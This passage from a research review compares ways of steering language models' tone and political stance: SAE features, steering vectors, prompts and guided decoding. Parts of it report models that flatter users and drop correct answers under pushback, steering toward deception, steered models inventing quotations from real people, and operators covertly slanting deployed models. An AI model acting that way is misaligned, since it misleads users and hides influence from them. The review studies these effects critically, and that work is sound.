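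To find candidate features, they wrote pairs of sentences in which people react to the same situation in opposite ways, and looked for features that were active much more often on one side than the other. They then steered with each candidate at strengths from −5 to 5 times its maximum activation, and kept only those whose effect on open-ended answers grew steadily with strength. This steering test removes features that detect a trait but don't produce it.

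Steering with the chosen features at five times the maximum in either direction moved the model's answers to a personality questionnaire both ways for most traits, with almost no invalid answers. CAA also worked in both directions for agreeableness and openness. For extraversion and conscientiousness, it moved the answers only one way and left the model unable to answer about 20% of the questions. When CAA was used for neuroticism, the model could hardly write anything meaningful.

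This is a good result for single features, but the comparison was uneven. Zhang and colleagues checked that a strength of 5 suited their features, but for CAA they used a strength of 2 from earlier work for every trait. At a lower strength, CAA might not have broken the text. They also had no prompt baseline. Their questionnaire scores are weak evidence of how a paragraph sounds.

Adjusting the features affected the model's skills as well as its tone. In a test of social skills, turning up extraversion improved teamwork and self-expression but made the model worse at managing details. These side effects might be a problem for a developer who wants only a livelier tone.

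Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, started from words rather than sentences. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten related words from human word-association data, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy, and collected every feature those words activated. In English this gave 8,249 features, about half of the SAE's 16,000, so a word list alone is far from selective. For steering, they narrowed these to small sets, which they report changed the emotional tone of replies stably and naturally in chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

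### From "be enthusiastic" to "say hooray"

A request for a tone can be vague or exact. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested both with a benchmark called SteerEval, which divides each target into three levels. For sentiment, one target runs like this:

- Level 1, what to express: high enthusiasm
- Level 2, how to express it: celebratory emphasis
- Level 3, the exact wording: the word "hooray"

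The researchers compared prompts with dense vectors and used no SAE features. Each level had eight targets per subject area, and they tuned the strength of each vector separately. GPT-4.1 mini rated each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it matched the target, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The table gives the harmonic mean of these ratings for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. RePS trains a vector on pairs of better and worse replies.

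| Method | Sentiment 1 | Sentiment 2 | Sentiment 3 | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

At level 1, the vectors did about as well as the prompt. They often expressed the target more strongly but followed the instruction less well. On sentiment, RePS scored 3.27 for expressing the target and 3.41 for following the instruction, while the prompt scored 2.87 and 3.86. At level 2, the vectors did worse on sentiment but held up on personality, where RePS beat the prompt. At level 3, they fell far behind the prompt, and the drop was even steeper on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

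Difference-in-means barely improved on no steering at level 3. In most of those cases the best strength found was 1, the lowest value listed, which suggests that stronger steering damaged the text without producing the word "hooray". That makes sense for a vector averaged over whole replies, since the word takes up only a token or two of each.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why prompts did so well on *AxBench*, where many of the concepts are narrow. This is fairly good news for tone, since people who want a warmer assistant rarely mind which words it uses. But the vague levels are harder to score. On 432 replies that people also rated, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.96 at level 3 but only 0.81 at level 1.

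### Which styles respond?

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 stylistic preferences on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They too used difference-in-means vectors rather than an SAE. For each preference, they looked for the layer and steering strength that expressed it most while keeping coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

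Six preferences were among the ten most effective on both Qwen and Llama: formal tone, informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective on both: rhyme, screenplay, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional expressions. Some depended on the model, with emojis working well on Qwen and onomatopoeia on Llama. When steering failed, Qwen's output tended to become incoherent, while Llama's more often didn't show the preference.

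Subbiah and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of the text a style affects. Formality influences almost every choice of word, so the same push at every token suits it, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. This doesn't explain why steering works badly for third-person narration, which runs through a whole text, but well for rhetorical questions, which are single sentences. Their other explanation, that vectors work best for styles the model already tends to use, may fit these cases better.

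Steering also seems to work well for strong emotions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used it to rewrite texts with a different emotion and reports that it worked especially well for sadness, anger and fear. The paper also warns that anger and contempt may produce more forceful rewrites than other emotions.

The widest range of targets is in Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, which also goes by the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*. They compared prompting with difference-in-means steering, without an SAE, on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. These are the average scores out of 100 for how strongly the replies showed the behaviour:

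| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. If so, tone should be a good target. Results for the fifth type, style and formatting, were mixed. Double spacing worked, but the vector for capital letters often did worse than a prompt, even though capitals for emphasis were among the best styles in the other study.

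The behaviour scores don't measure how much steering damages the text. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted replies averaged about 88 and 80. If the steered averages include the strongest settings tested, they overstate the damage at a sensible strength.

The ranking of behaviours is also uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, personality traits peaked lower than character types, which reverses the order in the table. Their methods section lists fine-tuning as a third approach, but their results cover only steering and prompting.

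They found that the size of the contrast between a vector's positive and negative examples didn't predict how well steering worked (the correlation was −0.05). More examples did help in their test with a vegan persona, where a larger set allowed stronger steering before the text broke down. It is therefore probably better to collect more examples than to look for more extreme ones.

### Using a tone in a different task

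Developers usually build a vector from short general questions and then use it for other tasks. When Subbiah and colleagues tested their vectors on writing emails and summaries, many styles were much weaker than on the original questions. The drop was larger for summaries, perhaps because they are usually impersonal and leave less room for style. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly on both models. Tweet style, one of the worst on the original questions, improved a lot, which suggests that the task can matter as much as the vector.

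Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because the judge changed along with the task. GPT-4.1 mini rated the original answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated the emails and summaries from −2 to 2 with different instructions. But the SAE-SSV vector also transferred weakly to Rotten Tomatoes, where the scale stayed the same. This suggests that control of tone weakens on new kinds of text, so it would be sensible to tune a tone on the kind of text it is meant for.

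### Several tones at once

People often want a combination, such as formal but warm. The obvious approach is to add both vectors, but this makes the total push larger, and any direction the two share gets pushed twice. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways around this. One removes from the second vector whatever points along the first. Another applies the vectors at different layers, and a third averages them after multiplying each by its own tuned strength. The last scales n vectors to length 1 and averages them:

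x′ = x + α · (v₁/‖v₁‖ + … + vₙ/‖vₙ‖) / n

The table shows the results for pairs of styles, with the average expression of the two styles first and coherence second, both out of 100:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap | 46.8 / 36.8 | 56.5 / 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 / 40.5 | 53.0 / 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 45.4 / 47.9 | 52.3 / 65.0 |
| Average at length 1, layer 16 | 36.5 / 97.0 | 46.2 / 94.5 |
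| Average at length 1, layer 20 | 56.4 / 75.9 | 49.2 / 87.6 |

Text from every method scored at least 15 points lower on style expression than text steered for each style alone. Only the length-1 averages kept the text coherent, and one style often came out stronger than the other. In tests with four styles on emails and summaries, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2.

Some of this loss comes from the formula. With a fixed α, each of two styles gets half the push it would get alone, and each of four gets a quarter. If the vectors are unrelated, the total push also shrinks, to 71% of α with two styles and 50% with four. That would explain why text steered with averages of length-1 vectors became more coherent but showed each style less as Subbiah and colleagues added styles. Raising α should restore some of the expression, but α would then need retuning for each number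 of styles. It may be easier to collect examples that are both formal and warm and build one vector from them.

These combinations didn't include SAE features. SAE-SSV moves several features together, but all toward a single target, and training sets their strengths jointly.

### How far do results from dense vectors apply to features?

Feature steering adds a direction to the model's activations, as dense-vector steering does, so problems caused by adding a direction, such as incoherence at high strength or weak control of rhyme, should affect both methods.

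The directions can differ greatly. A dense vector built from formal and informal texts picks up everything that separates them on average, including contractions, sentence length and vocabulary. A single feature may cover only one of these, much as no single feature captured slang. A dense vector can therefore control a tone well even if the SAE has no single feature for it. For exact wording, a feature could work better, because an SAE may have a feature for one particular word, which an average over whole replies would dilute. The poor level-3 scores in SteerEval are therefore weak evidence of how well features would perform.

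*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer direct evidence that an SAE helps with style. Its method, GLASS, imitates how a particular person writes. GLASS averages the feature strengths over the person's past texts, decodes the average into a vector, and adds that vector at one layer of Llama 3 8B. At another layer, it adds a dense vector for the kind of text requested. On four sets of writing tasks, GPT-5 rated the results between 1.99 and 2.16 out of 5, slightly above the 1.92 to 2.01 for a method that fine-tunes the model for each user. Removing the SAE vector hurt the results more than removing the dense one.

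However, the SAE vector is closer to a dense vector than it looks. The decoder only multiplies by a matrix and adds an offset, so decoding an average gives the same result as averaging the decoded activations:

W_dec · average(z) + b_dec = average(x̂)

The vector is therefore the user's average activation, minus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues also tested the plain average activation, which did worse. On one task, its overlap with the person's real writing was 0.156, against 0.177 for the SAE vector alone. The SAE may have helped by dropping details unrelated to style, or the two vectors may have been applied at different layers and strengths. Removing the SAE vector doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would replace it with the plain average at the same layer, tuned equally carefully.

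That study's comparison with prompting is hard to trust because something probably went wrong with the prompting baseline. On another task, adding five examples of the person's writing to the prompt cut the overlap from 0.44 to 0.16, far below the model's score with no personal information.

Chen and colleagues found better evidence for features in a separate test, where they changed the topics and lengths of the past texts. Performance fell less with styles extracted by the SAE than with those extracted by dense methods. If this holds for other models, features would be most useful when a developer's examples of a tone all come from one subject.

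## How well do features set stance?

SAE features can change which positions a model picks in multiple-choice tests and how readily it gives in to a user who disagrees. There is much less evidence that they change what a model argues in open-ended text, and most of that evidence is selected examples.

### Why is stance harder to score than tone?

A text can sound partisan without changing sides, and it can take a side in neutral language. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) gives examples of both from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, steered along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Given a prompt about repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal whether it was steered left or right. Steered left, it quoted a Democratic senator calling repeal "reckless", and steered right, it listed medical associations that were against it. Given a prompt about a $15 minimum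 wage, the model steered right wrote that the increase would cost the average family about $1,200 a year, citing a libertarian think tank. That sentence argues against the increase without any heated language. A judge that looks for partisan language could get both cases wrong.

People also disagree about stance. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), two annotators marked whether 200 documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection.

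For scoring, a model has a stance on a policy statement if it consistently supports or opposes it. Each of 239 statements appears in six wordings with 12 instructions, and the model answers each combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. Two of the six wordings reverse the statement, which lowers the score of a model that agrees with everything.

Most tests force the model to choose an answer, which makes scoring easy but rules out a balanced reply. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that this may be why many studies find language models lean left. A forced choice can also reflect the wording of the question more than any preference. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute, then which had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name the other country the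 second time, but this happened reliably in only 31 of 79 scenarios. One base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so comparing them provides very weak evidence of a preference.

Taking a position on a public question is also different from agreeing with the user. A model that supports closing the town's main street to cars, whoever asks, has a stance. If it instead adopts each user's view of the closure, it is sycophantic and may have no settled position. Telling these apart takes at least two versions of each question, from users on opposite sides.

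### Political features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early study of features and stance. It appeared five months after Golden Gate Claude and used the same model, which newer ones have since replaced. The researchers chose 29 features with labels such as left-wing ideologies, opposition to abortion, gender bias awareness and political neutrality. They tried steering factors from −20 to 20 and measured the model's accuracy on general-knowledge and medical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, so the researchers kept their other tests within it.

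One of those tests was BBQ, a set of questions that tempt a model to answer from stereotypes. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives to a strength of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without making the answers less accurate. Other features did not do what their labels suggest. Moving "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and "she". With the feature at 5, it wrote only "she", then explained that most nurses have historically been women.

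The political tests used multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. Over the same range, the anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and the left-wing feature lowered it by 47. But the anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 22 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 4.

The political neutrality feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral. A model that chose between the two sides at random would also score 50%, so the result doesn't show that the model became more balanced.

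Prompts had strong effects too, and they also spilled over into other topics. The table shows how the model answered after Durmus et al. told it what to think about abortion:

| View in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
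| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |

The prompts moved the abortion answers across a 70-point range, more than any feature the study describes, though the strongest anti-abortion prompt worked less well than the milder one. The prompts also changed answers on immigration, which they didn't mention. Off-target effects are therefore not unique to features, and may partly reflect which opinions tend to appear together in the training text.

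The 29 features included three for agreement or empathy, but the study didn't test whether they made the model agree with users. It also didn't test what the model would argue in an essay.

### Steering partisan features in open-ended text

*The Neutral Mask*, from June 2026, does look at open-ended text. It compares the base Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version, which Meta made by training the base model further to be an assistant, a process called alignment training.

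The measurements come from *The Amplifying Mirror*. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the chat model and trained a linear classifier to predict the author's party from the activation at layer 18. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier distinguished them correctly about 94% of the time. Its weights form a direction w, and the partisan score of an activation x is x · w. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

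Tam also trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the tweets and read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the highest-ranked features. Five features responded to political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or support for progressive laws. Others responded to the style of political writing. One of these responded to numbered points, cited sources and formal questions in tweets on subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl.

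Without steering, the base model often completed sentences in a partisan voice. For example, it continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The chat model called abortion access a complex topic and set out arguments on both sides. Across 84 prompts, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the chat model's only from −0.01 to 0.39.

The chat model's average partisan score was 0.17, on the Republican side, even though its text was neutral. Tam traced about two-thirds of this to a constant in the SAE's decoder that reflects the SAE's training tweets. Most of the features' net contribution came from the one for formal writing, whose top tweets were mostly Republican, so the score was partly measuring style.

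Tam tested steering with two policy features, three register features and, as a control, w itself. Tam added each one to the activations for 12 prompts at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, which gives 6 × 5 × 12 = 360 texts per model. These are the political examples in the paper, all at a strength of 6. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.

| Prompt and feature | Base, unsteered | Base, steered | Chat, steered |
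|---|---|---|---|
| DEI programmes are… (attacks on Biden) | "not only a good idea, they are the law" | "a joke" | describes the programmes' aims |
| DEI programmes are… (progressive advocacy) | as above | "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity" | describes their aims and mentions historical barriers |
| Abortion access should be… (progressive advocacy) | "a right, not a privilege" | "a right, not a privilege" | calls the issue "highly debated and complex" |

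Both models gave ordinary advice on a prompt about cooking steak. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the generated text.

Only the first row shows a reversal. In the other two rows, the base model already favoured the progressive side before steering. The paper doesn't score the 360 texts for stance or compare the features with random directions, so it's unclear how often steering changed the base model's position.

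### Does alignment training leave partisan structure intact?

Part of this claim is well supported. The chat model's activations separate the two parties, so alignment training can't have erased the distinction. A feature found in the chat model also made one of the base model's texts hostile, which suggests that the two models share some structure.

But "intact" implies a comparison of the structure before and after training, and Tam didn't train a classifier on the base model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan. The chat format could also explain some of the narrowing in scores. If every chat prompt ended with the same formatting tokens, the final activations would be more alike whatever the topic.

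The paper also points out that steering moved the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models. This follows from the definition of the score:

(x + αd) · w − x · w = α(d · w)

The result doesn't depend on x, so it would be the same for any model with activations of the same length. It isn't evidence that the two models use the direction in the same way.

All five policy features were inactive in the chat model on all 84 prompts. However, the SAE had learned these features from the chat model's own activations on tweets, so they do become active when that model reads partisan text. The finding is therefore limited to the model's response to short, mostly neutral prompts.

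The claim that training severed the connection is the weakest part, because a strength of 6 may be too low. In the Eiffel Tower replication, which steered the same chat model at a nearby layer, a strength of 8 often had little effect. *The Amplifying Mirror* reports that pushing the activation along w by 15–30% of the activation's length reversed the chat model's stance. The model called Medicare for All "more equitable and effective" when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right.

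In those tests the model continued the sentences like a base model instead of replying to them, so its usual balance may depend partly on the chat format. Tam takes the reversals as a sign that the neutrality is fragile. The reversals also mean the connection was never fully cut. The evidence fits the more modest claim that the chat model is less sensitive to small pushes along these features.

Studies disagree about where models' political stances come from. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.88) between the stances in training data and those of the models. The correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through later training, which fits Tam's account. Bladon and Bent found nearly the opposite for disputes between countries: six of seven base models were close to neutral, and further training usually moved models towards the developer's country or region.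 Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China. Bladon and Bent caution that base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Alignment training may well mute some stances and create others.

### Features for being addressed

The best evidence on agreement with the user comes from Sun, Jun and colleagues in *No Matter Who You Are* (October 2026). They suspected that chat models flatter people because training teaches the models both to address a listener and to please that listener. They therefore started by looking for features linked to addressivity, the quality of being directed at someone, rather than a feature for agreement.

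They compared texts with the same content but different cues:

- **Template:** the model's own chat format, or a format from another model.
- **Context:** an instruction to respond to the user, or one to continue a text.
- **Pronoun:** "I think the answer is B", or "My friend thinks the answer is B".

Two features were chosen for each cue, the one that increased most in the first version and the one that increased most in the second. Adding the first feature's direction should strengthen the cue, and adding the second's should weaken it. Removing most of these directions from a model made it worse at identifying whom a message in a group chat was for, so they seem to be involved in recognising an addressee.

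The table shows results for the context features, which had the strongest effects, in the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first row is the share of correct answers that the model abandoned after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The second is how much more often the model validated the poster than human respondents did, on posts by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. The third is the average number of turns before the model gave up an assigned position in a debate.

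| Measure | Model | Cue weakened | Unsteered | Cue strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | Gemma | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| | Llama | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| Extra validation, in points | Gemma | 41 | 50 | 81 |
| | Llama | 25 | 50 | 62 |
| Turns before changing sides | Gemma | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| | Llama | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Weakening the cue reduced sycophancy on every measure, but the models kept only slightly more of their correct answers, and Llama still abandoned two-thirds of them. The effect on validation was much larger, but validation is partly a matter of tone, since a reply can acknowledge someone's feelings without taking their side. The debates are better evidence about stance, and in them the models kept their positions somewhat longer.

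Sun and colleagues found significant effects in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma and 54 of 60 for Llama. Two of Llama's six steering conditions used the same feature, so some of those comparisons are repeats. Random features at the same layer and strength had no such effect. Sun and colleagues also report that weakening the cues didn't meaningfully harm conversation or instruction-following. But strengthening the context cue in Gemma lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions by about five points, so part of the rise in abandoned answers may come from damage to the model.

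The same method hardly worked on the base models. None of the 32 comparisons for Gemma was significant in the intended direction, and only 4 of 32 were for Llama. But the researchers often used very different strengths in the chat and base versions. To strengthen the context cue, for example, they used 70 in Gemma's chat version and 7 in its base version. The pronoun features are a fairer comparison because their strengths were similar in both versions of Gemma. They also affected only the chat version.

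A further test added the same base-model feature to both versions and measured the gap between the logits of a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer. The gap moved much further towards the sycophantic answer in the chat models. In Llama, however, a shift of 1.8 on knowledge questions raised agreement with the user's wrong answer by only 0.4 percentage points, so a large change in logits can produce very little change in behaviour.

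Sun and colleagues also trained Gemma base models to reply to "John" instead of "user". The models were about equally sycophantic towards other names, which suggests that having an addressee matters more than who it is. (Reward training can also produce sycophancy.)

### Other ways to change political stance

Methods without SAE features have also moved political answers. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B through its attention heads. They trained a classifier on each head's output to tell liberal from conservative text, picked the best 256 of the 1,024 heads, and added a difference-in-means vector to each. This shifted the model's average position on the Political Compass, a 62-question test, in the intended direction for all 11 prompt wordings.

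The vectors came only from English text but also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. In some of these languages, steering also made more answers unusable. At a strength of 25, steering left raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, about half of the test. In English, the average was only 1.4. The remaining Turkish answers are weak evidence of the model's stance.

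Fine-tuning can separate ideologies more finely. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three small models for each of five American political positions, from progressive left to conservative right. The training material included politicians' statements, party manifestos and bills. On one political test, explicit prompts alone produced a statistically insignificant gap of 4.2 points between the two extremes, while fine-tuning alone produced a gap of 28.5 points. Adding the prompt to a fine-tuned model helped little, and neighbouring positions often remained hard to tell apart.

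Fine-tuning did not always work better than prompting. Paschalides and colleagues also asked the models which bills they would co-sponsor and placed each model on a scale from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most conservative). Progressive-left politicians averaged 0.11. Llama 3 8B matched that score with only a prompt, but scored 0.26 after fine-tuning. The study started from base models, which put prompts at a disadvantage on the questionnaires. In Durmus et al., a prompt alone moved a chat model's answers on abortion by tens of points.

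These methods and Anthropic's features were tested largely on fixed questions, so the results don't show that a model can argue the new position well. SAE-SSV produced longer political text, but some outputs counted as successes did not argue for the intended side.

### Reducing slant or hiding it

Steering can make a model more balanced or more partisan. Anthropic saw its neutrality and multiple-perspectives features as a promising way to reduce social bias. Tam suggests testing whether removing the partisan direction would help in deployed models. Sun and colleagues show that features can reduce sycophancy, but warn that someone could also use them to increase it, which would be especially harmful in medical or legal advice.

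The main worry is concealment. Someone could find and read a slanted system prompt, but steering and fine-tuning leave no instruction in the conversation. Gurgurov and colleagues warn that an operator could promote an ideology without users' knowledge, and argue that any product using their method should disclose that it does. Paschalides and colleagues raise a similar concern that fine-tuned models could write more convincing propaganda or targeted disinformation.

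Hidden steering can matter even when the user's question isn't political. When Tam asked what the American Dream means today, the model steered left described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates about the treatment of people of colour, and the model steered right introduced an episode of a conservative radio show. Steering also led the model to attribute invented statements to real people. Even at the lowest strength tested, steering right produced a quotation from a Republican congressman about a tax rise of 20–30%, which Tam couldn't trace to anything the congressman had said.

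Removing slant is harder than adding it. With the partisan direction removed, the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", while its text on some other topics leaned left. Someone also has to decide what an unslanted answer would be. Ceron and colleagues prefer the word "stance" to "bias" because people often assume a "bias" needs correcting. A developer who steers towards balance decides for users what counts as balanced, so the case for disclosure applies here too.

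## How does feature steering compare with classifier-guided decoding?

No published study seems to compare SAE steering directly with classifier-guided decoding on tone or stance, so the comparison has to rely on how the two methods work and how each performs against prompting. Guided decoding can respond to the text written so far, and most versions need only the model's output probabilities. But it usually needs at least one extra model that recognises the attribute, and on chat models it tends to perform worse than prompting, as does steering with a single SAE feature.

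### Bayes' rule at each token

Suppose a developer wants text with an attribute a, such as warmth. The model has already computed a probability for each candidate token x. Bayes' rule shows how that probability should change if the text is to have the attribute:

p(x | text, a) = p(x | text) · p(a | text, x) / p(a | text)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the software can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

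p(x | text, a) ∝ p(x | text) · p(a | text, x)

The first factor is the model's probability for the token x. The second is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to have the attribute if x comes next.

To control the strength, the software raises the classifier's score to a power α. This is the same as adding α · log p(a | text, x) to the token's logit. The table shows the effect on a review that begins "The hotel was":

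| Next word | Model's probability | Classifier's score | Guided, α = 1 | Guided, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| delightful | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

For "fine", the product is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The three products add up to 0.42, and 0.30 / 0.42 is 0.71. At α = 1, "fine" and "delightful" each gain about 11 percentage points, and "fine" stays well ahead because the model already favoured it. At α = 3, "delightful" is almost as likely, and at α = 10 its probability reaches 98%. Strong guidance therefore has the same problem as strong feature steering, since one word can win whether or not it suits the sentence. (Reward-based training aims at a distribution of the same form, with a reward in place of the classifier's score.)

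The second factor in the formula takes a lot of computation. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and a plain classifier would have to read the text once for each of them before the model could choose the next one. The main methods differ in how they avoid this.

### PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), is the closest of the four to feature steering because it changes activations. Its classifier is either a list of words or a single trained layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. PPLM doesn't score the candidates. It uses the classifier's gradient to find a change in the activations that makes the attribute more likely. As *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) describes it, the change ΔH applies to H, the stored activations of earlier tokens. It starts at zero and grows in small steps:

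ΔH ← ΔH + η · (∇ log p(a | X) + ∇ log p(X))

Here X is the text so far and η is the step size. The first gradient strengthens the attribute, and the second keeps the text likely under the unmodified model. *Taming the Beast* (2021) includes a further step that blends the new probabilities with the original ones, to keep the model from producing nonsense that satisfies the classifier. PPLM repeats the updates for every token, which makes it extremely slow.

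*GeDi* (2020) gets every candidate's score at once by using a second language model as the classifier. This guide model has learned to write differently after a code such as "positive" or "negative". If p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities under the wanted and unwanted codes, and both classes are equally common, then

p(a | text, x) = p⁺(text, x) / (p⁺(text, x) + p⁻(text, x))

Comparing the two codes also removes some of the bias the guide picks up from its training data. A guide trained on film reviews tends to assign extra probability to words like "cinematic". But if "cinematic" has a 2% chance under both codes at the start of a text, its score is a neutral 50%. If "delightful" has a 4% chance under one code and 0.5% under the other, its score for the first code is 89%.

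Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, addressed a different weakness. Ordinary classifiers learn from complete texts, but guidance has to judge unfinished ones. FUDGE trains its classifier to predict from an opening whether the whole text will have the attribute, then uses that score s directly:

p(x | text, a) ∝ p(x | text) · s(text, x)

FUDGE needs only the base model's logits and one classifier score for each candidate token. The score predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. In one of the FUDGE paper's three tests, the method made machine translations more formal. Looking ahead matters even more for stance, because a reply about a street closure that opens "I can see how much you care about this street" could go on to support the closure or oppose it.

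DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, replaces the classifier with two language models. An expert has been fine-tuned on text with the attribute, and an anti-expert on text with its opposite. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

This is a little like subtracting means to get a difference-in-means vector, except that the software subtracts at the output and repeats the step for every token. It first discards tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, so the experts' logits can't make an absurd word likely again. All three models need the same vocabulary so that each logit refers to the same token in every model.

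Liu and colleagues timed most of these methods on one GPU with GPT-2 Large, writing 20 tokens at a time. Dividing by 20 gives a rough cost per token:

| Method | Extra model | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | none | 5 ms |
| DExperts | two language models | 9–17 ms |
| GeDi | one language model with codes | 14 ms |
| PPLM | one small classifier | 1,270 ms |
| FUDGE | one classifier for unfinished text | not timed |

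An ordinary classifier can also be fast enough if it evaluates fewer tokens. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) applies the classifier only to the language model's 100 most likely next tokens. It can also skip guidance at steps where the next token is already fairly predictable. Guiding only about half of the tokens worked almost as well as guiding all of them, much as Eshraghi and colleagues found for feature steering. However, the classifier has to process the text again each time, so it is slower than GeDi and DExperts on texts longer than about 50 tokens.

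Sitdikov and colleagues also compared two ways to steer away from an attribute. One multiplies each word's probability by the probability that the attribute is absent, and the other divides it by the probability that the attribute is present. If two words have toxicity scores of 1% and 20%, the first method gives them similar weights, 0.99 and 0.80, while the second gives the less toxic word 20 times the weight of the other. The second method reduced toxicity more and produced more fluent text.

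### Does guidance still beat a prompt?

Most of this work used GPT-2, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tested guidance on instruction-tuned models. Human raters used a scale of 1 to 10 to score how well continuations from the chat version of Mistral 7B showed a requested quality. "Zero-shot" means the prompt gave no examples.

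| Method | Exciting | Sensationalist |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.76 | 7.08 |
| DExperts | 6.84 | 6.91 |
| FUDGE | 6.97 | 7.18 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 7.53 | 7.20 |
| Human writer | 7.44 | 7.24 |

For positive sentiment, the prompt scored 8.11 and FUDGE scored 7.49 on the same model, and the prompted text was also more fluent. Each prompt was a single plain sentence that nobody had tuned. The human baseline deserves less weight because it came from one of the paper's two authors. The study also didn't combine guidance with a prompt, although dense steering vectors often worked best when combined with one.

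Two more recent studies seem more favourable to guidance. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran 12 systems on the same four datasets and scored the output with the same three classifiers. The table shows how often the text had the requested sentiment or topic. Prior CTG is a fine-tuning method.

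| System | Sentiment | Topic | Seconds per text (sentiment) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
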